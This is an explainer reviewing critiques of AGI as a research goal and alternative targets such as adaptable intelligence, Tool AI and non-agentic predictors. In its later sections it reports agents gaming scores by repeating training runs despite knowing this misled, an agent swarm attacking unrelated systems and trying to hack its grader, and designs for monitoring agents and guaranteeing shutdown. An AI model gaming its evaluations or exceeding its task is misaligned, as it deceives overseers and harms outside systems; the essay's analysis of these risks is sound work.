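A laboratory takes on "generality debt" when it relies on a system's generality to put off deciding what the system is for, how to test it and which uses matter most. It resembles "technical debt" in software, where a shortcut creates more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including performing many tasks fixed in advance, being trainable for any task, coping with unfamiliar data and handling several kinds of input. They note that most papers about generality never define it, even though a system may do well by one meaning and badly by another.

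Margaret Mitchell gave Hendrix a more concrete version of this argument. She said developers train a model on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and then call it general. In her view, the word "general" covers many different things that the developers haven't examined, so they cannot predict how the system will behave.

The AGI goal contributes more to this trap than to the other five, because generality is explicitly part of the goal. But putting off a decision can be wise, as Altman and Pachocki argue by comparing AI to electricity. The October mathematics release supports their argument, since OpenAI did not have to design a system for each problem.

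Testing a model is unusually easy in mathematics, because the problems already exist and proofs can be checked. In other fields, someone has to develop the tests and a way to judge the answers. A law firm that wants to use GPT-6 Astra can learn very little from its mathematics scores, and has to work out for itself which of its tasks the model can do safely.

### Normalized exclusion

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the people who set AI's goals leave out affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without large computing resources. Their best-known example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, an error they say still occurred more than eight years after it became public. The software was built for a narrow task, so the example shows that exclusion does harm but doesn't connect that harm to AGI.

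They have better evidence on the other two groups. A developer who believes a system will be good at everything has less reason to consult doctors about medicine or teachers about teaching. Journalists then report, without asking the experts, that AI will replace them. Salvaggio told Hendrix that the field also selects for people who accept some of the assumptions behind AGI, since only they are interested enough to work on it, and then rewards them for accepting those assumptions.

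A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is the clearest case of a few people setting the goal. In December 2024, reporters revealed that the two companies had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They settled this between themselves, although the goal is supposed to be "for all of humanity" and the public definition in OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention profit.

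Most universities couldn't afford the computing needed to train the largest models, whatever the goal was called. Still, recent results have made this exclusion more serious, because mathematicians outside OpenAI could read the October model's answers but couldn't choose the questions it was given.

### Specific goals, many goals and more people

The first recommendation from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that researchers describe their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific language. This is partly to prevent what they call "conceptual arbitrage", where developers can profit because outsiders may think a goal is more ambitious than the developers mean it to be. One of the sixteen researchers later made the same point more bluntly in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, calling AGI a "thought exercise" that distracts from better-defined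 goals. Margaret Mitchell suggested to Hendrix that policymakers ask what the technology should be useful for, and what a company would have to demonstrate for each use.

They also recommend pluralism, which means pursuing many worthwhile goals by many routes, and inclusion, which means letting users, experts from other fields, data annotators and affected people help choose the goals. They cite research in which diverse groups solved problems well and teams with little hierarchy innovated more. Pluralism separates them from some other critics of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, rejects AGI as a north star but replaces it with another single target, adaptability.

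It is less clear how pluralism would handle projects that are too large to divide. Suppose a public fund has 1,000 units of computing a year, and training one leading model takes 600. If the fund divides the units equally among twenty groups with different goals, each gets 50 and none can train the model. If the fund trains the model first, the groups share the remaining 400 units, but each can adapt the model to its own purpose. Similarly, several experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, share one accelerator.

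So people with different goals can share an expensive instrument. This fits less well with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main practical example of pluralism, which is to spread computing more evenly among goals and approaches. But they say in a footnote that strong consensus may be crucial in some circumstances, such as collective action on climate, and that they object to assuming from the start that research needs it. A shared model would be consistent with this if the groups first agreed that they needed one. They would also have to agree on its training data and tests, whereas a company that trains a model alone makes those choices for everyone.

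The recommendations don't give researchers something new to build on or test, which has helped earlier proposals succeed. Yang and colleagues compared their 191 papers with a small, hand-picked set of works that had changed the direction of machine learning, and found that the hand-picked works usually did offer this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the closest of them to a pure position paper, described five problems and proposed experiments on each. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't offer an equivalent list of goals, so a researcher they persuaded to stop pursuing AGI would still have to decide what to do instead.

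### Could a better definition repair the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider one alternative to their position, which is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. Their example is the work of Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed levels of AGI similar to those for self-driving cars. The levels rate a system separately on how well it performs and how many tasks it covers, and each level comes with its own tests and risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this reduces the illusion of consensus and makes some of the values explicit, and that they cannot rule out a version of the AGI goal that avoids the traps.

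Others have since tried to define AGI. The 33 people who signed *A Definition of AGI* include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Their agreement suggests that the dispute may be less stubborn than it looks, though people can accept the same definition and still want different things. Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who published a month earlier, agree with the ICML paper that the dispute is "value-laden", yet responded with a rival definition.

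Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons why repair would not be enough. The first is that people usually want AGI as a north star because it would unify the field, and a single unifying vision conflicts with specificity and pluralism. This assumes that they are right to recommend specificity and pluralism, which a defender of AGI may not accept. A graded definition of AGI with tests at each level can also be quite specific. The argument succeeds against making AGI the field's only goal, but it doesn't rule out AGI as one goal among many.

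Their next reason is that the AGI goal encourages hype. However carefully researchers define AGI, the words "intelligence" and "generality" suggest something that could meet countless needs, which helps people who want money or power. The announcements of September 2026 support this, since the executives used none of the careful definitions available. But this is mainly an objection to the term, which OpenAI could drop without changing its plans.

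Finally, they say that if the field must have an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is at least as vague as AGI. It doesn't specify which people should benefit, how much one group may lose so that another benefits, or whether future generations count. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already say that they want to benefit humanity, so this goal could also easily create an illusion of consensus. Not everyone even agrees that humans should be the only concern. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues for "planet-centered" AI, whose designers would treat people as one part of the Earth's connected systems.

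Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer in part that researchers already know how to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients, consumers or other particular groups, and that democratic deliberation could settle disputes about the common good. Nobody can judge a machine's general intelligence the way a patient can judge whether a treatment helped. But researchers can run these checks only after somebody has named the group and the need. "Benefiting human beings" reminds researchers to ask whom a project is for, but they would still need specific goals to guide their work.

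### The political critique

Other critics think the vagueness of the term AGI is useful to the people who promote it. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term lets technology executives promise endless abundance while collecting private investment and public money and avoiding accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt's remark that AGI will solve climate change, so nobody should worry about the emissions from AI, and Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of access to the AI instead of an income. They think such promises helped motivate the Stargate project and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

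Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words, and treat the idea that AI could do science autonomously as part of the myth. That part of their case is out of date, because language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But the political argument does not depend on the systems being weak. California's governor has suggested that AI could solve homelessness, but a machine that proves theorems does not build houses or persuade a neighbourhood to accept them. This argument directly contradicts Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence first and everything else afterwards. His plan may work for protein structures but not for housing, where people often know what would help but disagree about who should pay.

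In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attributed the desire to build AGI to seven movements that they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' aims include enhancing human bodies, settling space, using evidence in charity and giving weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, reports that Gebru and Torres traced the whole group back to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They drew on the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funded whom, and historical scholarship. The link is transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed.

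Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published by a magazine with ties to effective altruism, accepts part of this. Brennan gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the whole future, and an outsider who doesn't know this will struggle to follow their dispute. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to transform the human body. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because people who think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than people who don't.

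Two left-wing futurists, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, go further and call the TESCREAL idea a conspiracy theory. They say Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy. They discussed the subject again in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* *Against Contractionism*, an essay in Mindplex Magazine, similarly criticizes the label for reducing a diverse set of ideas to one simple conclusion.

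The early history of AGI gives Gebru and Torres some support, given Bruce Klein's interest in immortality. But McCarthy and Minsky wanted machines with much the same abilities in 1955, long before most of the seven movements existed. And a disreputable origin doesn't make a goal bad. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced statistical correlation, which scientists rightly still use.

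Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their historical claims. Engineers normally establish what a product is for and then test it for that use. If a company says its system can do anything, nobody can design tests to show what people should and shouldn't use it for, so Gebru and Torres consider such systems inherently unsafe. They recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by testing a general model on one job, such as summarising patients' notes, and forbidding staff to use it for anything else. Doing the same is much harder for the developer, whose millions of customers can ask for whatever they like.

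## The case that AGI is the wrong technical target

Two groups of critics expect AI to become extremely powerful but think AGI is the wrong target. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that researchers should pursue the ability to learn quickly and let systems specialise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in May 2025 that AGI isn't a milestone, because nothing in particular will follow from building it.

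### Are people general?

Most definitions of AGI use human ability as the standard of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues think this is circular, since it amounts to listing what people do well, calling the list general and concluding that people are general. Evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he loses to programs that aren't particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people are specialists with an unusual talent for learning new specialties.

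In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject a single scale of intelligence with the human level partway up. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. GPT-6 Astra, which is better at research mathematics than at office work, fits that description.

Demis Hassabis answered an earlier version of LeCun's argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because they could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data, like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time, memory and attention,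 so they can handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that they feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

They are right that unlimited time is a poor reason to call anyone general. But counting possible problems proves little. Twenty squares, each black or white, can make 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different pictures, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> ways to sort those pictures into two piles. Almost all of these ways follow no pattern, and people could learn them only by memorising the piles. A person who could learn every rule worth knowing would still know only a minuscule fraction of the total. And Carlsen's losses to computers show the limits of how well people play chess, not of how many things they can learn.

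### Three tests of a good goal

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. They then ask whether each definition is feasible in theory, whether it is consistent, meaning that a definition presented as general is general, and whether anyone could assess progress towards it. Every definition they examine fails at least one of these tests.

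| Definition | Test it fails | Their reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A Definition of AGI*: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Consistent | Human cognition isn't general, and the aim is needlessly narrow |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task people can do | Consistent | It covers only human tasks, and leaves out physical ones |
| François Chollet, an AI researcher: efficiency at acquiring new skills | Consistent | Chollet himself says people are general only in a limited sense |
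| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Feasible | No system with finite resources could perform so much without adapting |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Feasible | The range includes everything computable |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

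They also list OpenAI's definition a second time, where they wrongly credit it to Morris and colleagues and fail it for inconsistency.

The consistency failures are mostly about the word "general". A laboratory could rename its aim "human-range AI" and pass the consistency test without changing its experiments. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that wording matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think people are general may settle for imitating people. That worry is reasonable, but OpenAI hasn't settled for imitation, since it gives its models mathematical problems that no person has solved. The verdict on Morris and colleagues is also too quick. They ask for a wide range of tasks, and engineers will have to find out by trying how wide a range one system can cover.

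### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues' most mathematical argument uses a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 about programs that search for the best of a finite set of options. They proved that any two search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well when averaged equally over every possible way of scoring the options. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for programs that learn from examples, which is easier to illustrate.

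Suppose a program is given Monday's and Tuesday's weather, dry or wet, and has to predict Wednesday's. There are eight possible three-day records. One program, Repeat, predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and is right for four of them: dry-dry-dry, dry-wet-wet, wet-dry-dry and wet-wet-wet. Another program, Switch, predicts the opposite and is right for the other four. Every other rule also scores four, because each two-day beginning has one dry ending and one wet ending.

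In real weather, the eight records aren't equally likely. If each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, Repeat is right 80% of the time and Switch only 20%. The scores are reversed on a second task, predicting the shifts of a nurse who works days or nights, with an 80% chance of switching at each shift. Each program therefore averages 50% over the two tasks. A third program checks last year's records for each task and uses whichever rule worked better, so it scores 80% on both. It is more general than the other two, and does as well as each of them on its better task.

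The third program doesn't violate the theorem. It would be right only half the time when averaged over every possible history, including those in which last year's pattern reverses. It succeeds because, in both tasks, the past helps predict the future.

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every possible problem, when all problems count equally. Few definitions of AGI require such a method. Even Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't, because it gives simple environments more weight, though there may be other reasons to think it infeasible. If the theorem did rule out AGI, it would also rule out a system that learns everything quickly, because a fast learner also has to make assumptions about the problems it will face.

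Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. But the number of human tasks is finite, and practice at one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but they warn of "negative transfer", where tasks compete for a model's capacity and training on one makes the model worse at another. They see a sign of this in large models that send each request to a specialised part of the network.

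How much negative transfer matters is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaFold, which achieved its accuracy through data and design specific to proteins. The strongest evidence on the other side is the general model that made progress across most areas of mathematics in 2026. Neither case compares a specialist and a generalist with the same budget on the specialist's task. A general agent can also run a chess engine or AlphaFold as a tool, so users may not have to choose between the two. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a single system with specialised parts might predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as two specialists. Given that concession, their claim is more advice about how to build a broad system than a reason not to build one.

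### Aiming at adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend two likely routes to SAI: self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from patterns in unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system plan by predicting what its actions would do. They don't require either, because they think the field has already concentrated too heavily on one design.

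That design is the language model that produces text one piece at a time. LeCun has long argued that its errors compound. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong and no mistake is ever repaired, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

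Models have since written long proofs that a computer can check, which they could hardly have done if they never corrected their mistakes. Astra also does better on long tasks than the formula predicts. If it failed at a constant rate, its success rate would fall from 80% on 70-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of about three and a half hours, but it doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take about twelve hours. Part of the difference may arise because some long tasks are easy. LeCun was right that reliability falls with length, but he overestimated how quickly.

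Measuring how quickly a system learns has a clear advantage over testing finished skills, since the system can't succeed just by memorising the answers. It also draws attention to Astra's inability to carry lessons from one task to the next. But researchers would still have to choose which skills to time.

Suppose system A learns a new board game in 1 hour and a new laboratory procedure in 100 hours, while system B takes 20 hours and 60 hours. If the two tasks count equally, B is the faster learner, with an average of 40 hours against A's 50.5. If the game counts four times as much as the procedure, A is faster, with a weighted average of 20.8 hours against B's 28. Which system is more adaptable therefore depends on how important each task is.

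Goldfeder and colleagues require that tasks beyond human ability have "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones, but they leave the term undefined and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. These would produce different research programmes, since a treatment for a disease of the very poor may have little economic value even if people agree that it matters. The paper's summary also requires human tasks to be important, but its formal definition does not. SAI therefore has the hidden value judgement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find in AGI, although the word "utility" makes it easier to notice.

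### A bomb and a general-purpose technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply even if AGI were perfectly defined. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb because people who propose a "Manhattan Project for AGI" assume that the two goals are alike. The bomb was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and its use soon affected the war and the world order. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no particular level of ability to mark AGI's arrival, and they don't expect the economy to change on the day a company announces it.

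The second claim depends on how technologies spread. A laboratory may train a new model in months, but other companies must build products with it, and customers must learn to use them and reorganise their work. A hospital might have to retrain its staff, change who signs off a diagnosis and wait for a regulator to decide who is liable for mistakes. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to pass through these stages. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and it transformed the world because that growth lasted so long.

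Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view a month earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they disagree with people who treat AI as something like a separate species. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

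Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, how well a system can solve a given task, from power, its ability to change the world around it. Suppose a hospital uses the same model on two wards. On one, the model suggests drug doses and a pharmacist approves each of them. On the other, it orders the drugs itself. The model is equally capable on both wards, but the hospital has given it far more power on the second. They think companies will have strong business reasons to keep people in charge, and that governments can add to those reasons. This is a useful correction to arguments that infer control from intelligence alone. How reassuring it is depends on whether competing companies resist handing over authority to save money, and on whether a very capable system could gain power that nobody meant to give it.

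Each family of AGI definitions also has a flaw, in their view, for anyone who wants to know what AI will do to society:

- Definitions by effect, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, describe the world as much as the system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients, so nobody can settle the question in a laboratory.
- Definitions by inner workings are hard to check, and AI may transform society long before it thinks as people do.
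- Definitions by behaviour usually come down to benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

The announcements of September 2026 support the claim that declaring AGI is uninformative, because a business would not have learned from them which of its tasks to automate. A declaration can still matter when people have agreed in advance that it will, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their contract.

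But a goal can guide research without being a milestone, just as doctors pursue health without expecting to reach it on a particular day. A government can't sensibly fund AGI as it funded the atomic bomb, because it would not know how much more to spend or when to stop. So the argument is stronger against a national crash programme than against a laboratory that uses AGI to guide its research.

### Has adoption been slow?

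Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly, however, is about organisations changing how they work, which takes longer than starting to use a chatbot. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, looks at the same period in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) and finds AI adoption so normal that it is boring.

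Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work gives a better idea of the gap between what AI can do and how much it is used. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave models its employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. When one employee tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task. Hong and colleagues think the economic effects of AI are growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But 65% on real work is already high, and if models keep improving, the main obstacle to using them in many offices could soon be the organisation itself.

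*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical reply, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that this is the wrong question, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, even if employment changes slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on removing the obstacles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticise people who point out that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs but don't go on to ask how drug testing could become faster. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want society to become more resilient so that its safety doesn't depend only on well-behaved models. Faster drug testing and greater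 resilience are worthwhile goals for researchers and governments with or without AGI.

### When AI does AI research

The diffusion argument is weakest inside AI laboratories. A company that invents a better research assistant can use it the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators. If the assistant then helps to invent a better one, progress could speed up in a way it never did with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for this possibility in 2025 and called for early-warning systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He still does not expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

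There is now evidence of acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

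Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two had contributed equally to progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally for discovery, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Because easy ideas run out, she guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at twelve. If this process compounds, a simple extrapolation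 leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her result depends heavily on the first number. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation has algorithms improving 1.8 times as fast and gives a labour multiplier of about 3.2, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That would still be a large effect, but it would be much less certain how soon runaway progress could begin.

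Tests of whole research projects suggest that AI agents can do the engineering but struggle with the rest of the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clearly rejected, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of their credits, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and the sample was only two papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, also had a stake in the result because it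 bore on their own thesis. But a second run with a different model and software reproduced nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result from a test with a measurable goal. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. After an adjustment for training time, the best attempt by a model that hadn't seen the published method achieved 15% of its gains. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to improve their scores by chance, although they recognised in their transcripts that this would be misleading. A research team would therefore have to check everything they reported. Astra did better, but mostly because it remembered parts of the published method. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

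OpenAI's own figures show the same unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models. OpenAI says people are "still central" to AI development.

These results are compatible with METR's finding. AI can greatly speed up a laboratory by doing the engineering and the experiments with clear scores, while people choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. How long the acceleration can continue depends on whether AI learns to do the people's work too. None of the tests requires deciding whether a system is AGI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for. But if agents start to pass these tests, the break that Narayanan allows as an exception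 may have begun, and his expectation of slow change would lose much of its support.

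## The case for building tools instead of AGI

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nothing in particular would follow from building AGI, some critics think the consequences would be far too great. They regard AGI as a coherent goal that companies may soon reach, which is why they want the field to aim at something else. Anthony Aguirre makes this case in the most detail in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

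### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", which combines generality with autonomy (how far a system acts without a person's direction) and intelligence (how well it does its tasks). Full AGI, in his sense, has all three at or above the level of the best human experts. Much existing software has only one. An auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is intelligent, with superhuman skill at Go. A self-driving car has both autonomy and intelligence, but it can only drive.

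Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three properties, because a system that lacks any one of them can do less damage. A self-driving car can only make driving mistakes, and a person can ignore bad advice from a system that only answers questions. A system with all three could pursue its goal in a way its developers never thought of, in a field where they never tested it, and act before anyone objected. Developers can't rule this out by inspecting a model, because they train it instead of designing it and can't read its goals from its billions of numbers.

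The same combination would let a company replace workers instead of making them more productive. Aguirre believes this is why companies want AGI in particular, since wages are a substantial part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Even AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted wouldn't satisfy him, because it could still put most people out of work and give a few companies more power than governments have.

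Some evidence now supports the fear of losing control. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The agents fell well short of full AGI, so the incident suggests that autonomy is dangerous even before the other two properties reach expert level.

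Aguirre would also make an exception for an expert virology system, putting it under stricter rules even if it was narrow and passive. His three properties are therefore a better guide to which systems might escape control or replace workers than to which a terrorist could misuse.

### What Aguirre would build and what he would forbid

Aguirre's alternative is Tool AI, which is built to serve people on bounded tasks under their direction. It can be very powerful. For example, engineers might combine several specialised models with ordinary software to make a broad, capable system in which people can follow what passes between the parts. Where such a system acts by itself, he wants a numerical guarantee like those aircraft makers provide, giving the probability of a given failure and the justification for that number. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that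 a person can always shut the system down. So far, engineers can prove such things only for short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre expects AI to help them go further.

Aguirre would limit computing power to keep companies from going beyond tools. The necessary chips are scarce, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. He measures computing in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. He would start by capping the total computing behind a model's output at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about fifty times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and a system's speed at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second.

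The speed cap would affect some systems much more than others. By Aguirre's estimates, an ordinary language model needs at most 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so the cap would let it run ten thousand times faster than a person. But o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, would have needed roughly 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles at human speed.

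The caps would also weaken with time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with general models, in about five years a developer could use 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match a run that takes 10<sup>27</sup> today. Aguirre admits that a fixed cap would not be useful for very long at that rate.

Aguirre would therefore also change liability law. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would give companies a reason to leave out one of the properties, and legislators could make the change without first creating a new agency. Liability would do little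 to deter companies from risking a disaster too large for them to pay for, and Aguirre accepts that governments would eventually need to license the most capable systems.

He thinks people could probably manage Tool AI, at least while it stayed about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. AI systems have since passed that level, and GPT-6 Astra can work alone for days, so the case for tools now has to cover much stronger systems than he had in mind.

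### Three other targets

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, proposed an earlier alternative, comprehensive AI services, in 2019. He imagined a growing collection of programs, each doing a bounded task and then stopping. One might translate a contract, another might design a circuit, and some would develop new services. Together they could do anything AGI could, without any single agent pursuing aims of its own. Companies instead trained one general model and let it call on specialised software, which took less engineering than building thousands of separate services.

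Yoshua Bengio is trying to build AI that is general but not autonomous. He founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada and Germany have since promised it up to $300 million, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and takes no actions.

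Two features of the model's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. Developers score its predictions for accuracy, not for what happens when people act on them, so training doesn't reward it for steering events. They also label the text it learns from as claims made by particular people. If a manufacturer writes that its product is safe, the model learns that the manufacturer wrote this and has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

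*AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a model could supervise an agent. The agent proposes to install a software patch, the model forecasts the consequences, and another program allows the installation only if the risk is below a threshold. The people who set the threshold would have to consider whole projects as well as single steps, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

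*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., July 2026) argues formally that a model trained in this way would be honest and would not become an agent. This improves on a general hope that passive systems will stay passive. But a trained network only approximates the ideal predictor in the argument, so researchers still have to test how closely a large model matches it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a third target in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he argues that the world wants AI systems that solve particular problems and have real limits on their autonomy. His best example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the difficult cases that a leading medical journal sets its readers, while doctors solved about 20% at most. Outperforming doctors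 at diagnosis doesn't require a system that can also do unrelated work, such as running a company.

Suleyman's other examples fit his description less well. He also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, which sounds a lot like the "personal AGI" that Altman and Pachocki promise. He rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the announcement as an attempt to catch up in that race.

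| Target | Autonomy | Generality | Who directs it | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler's AI services | Each service does one bounded task | Broad only as a collection | People who order the services | A single agent that can manage a whole project |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | None, although it may supervise agents | Broad | People who ask the questions and set the risk thresholds | Acting on its own predictions |
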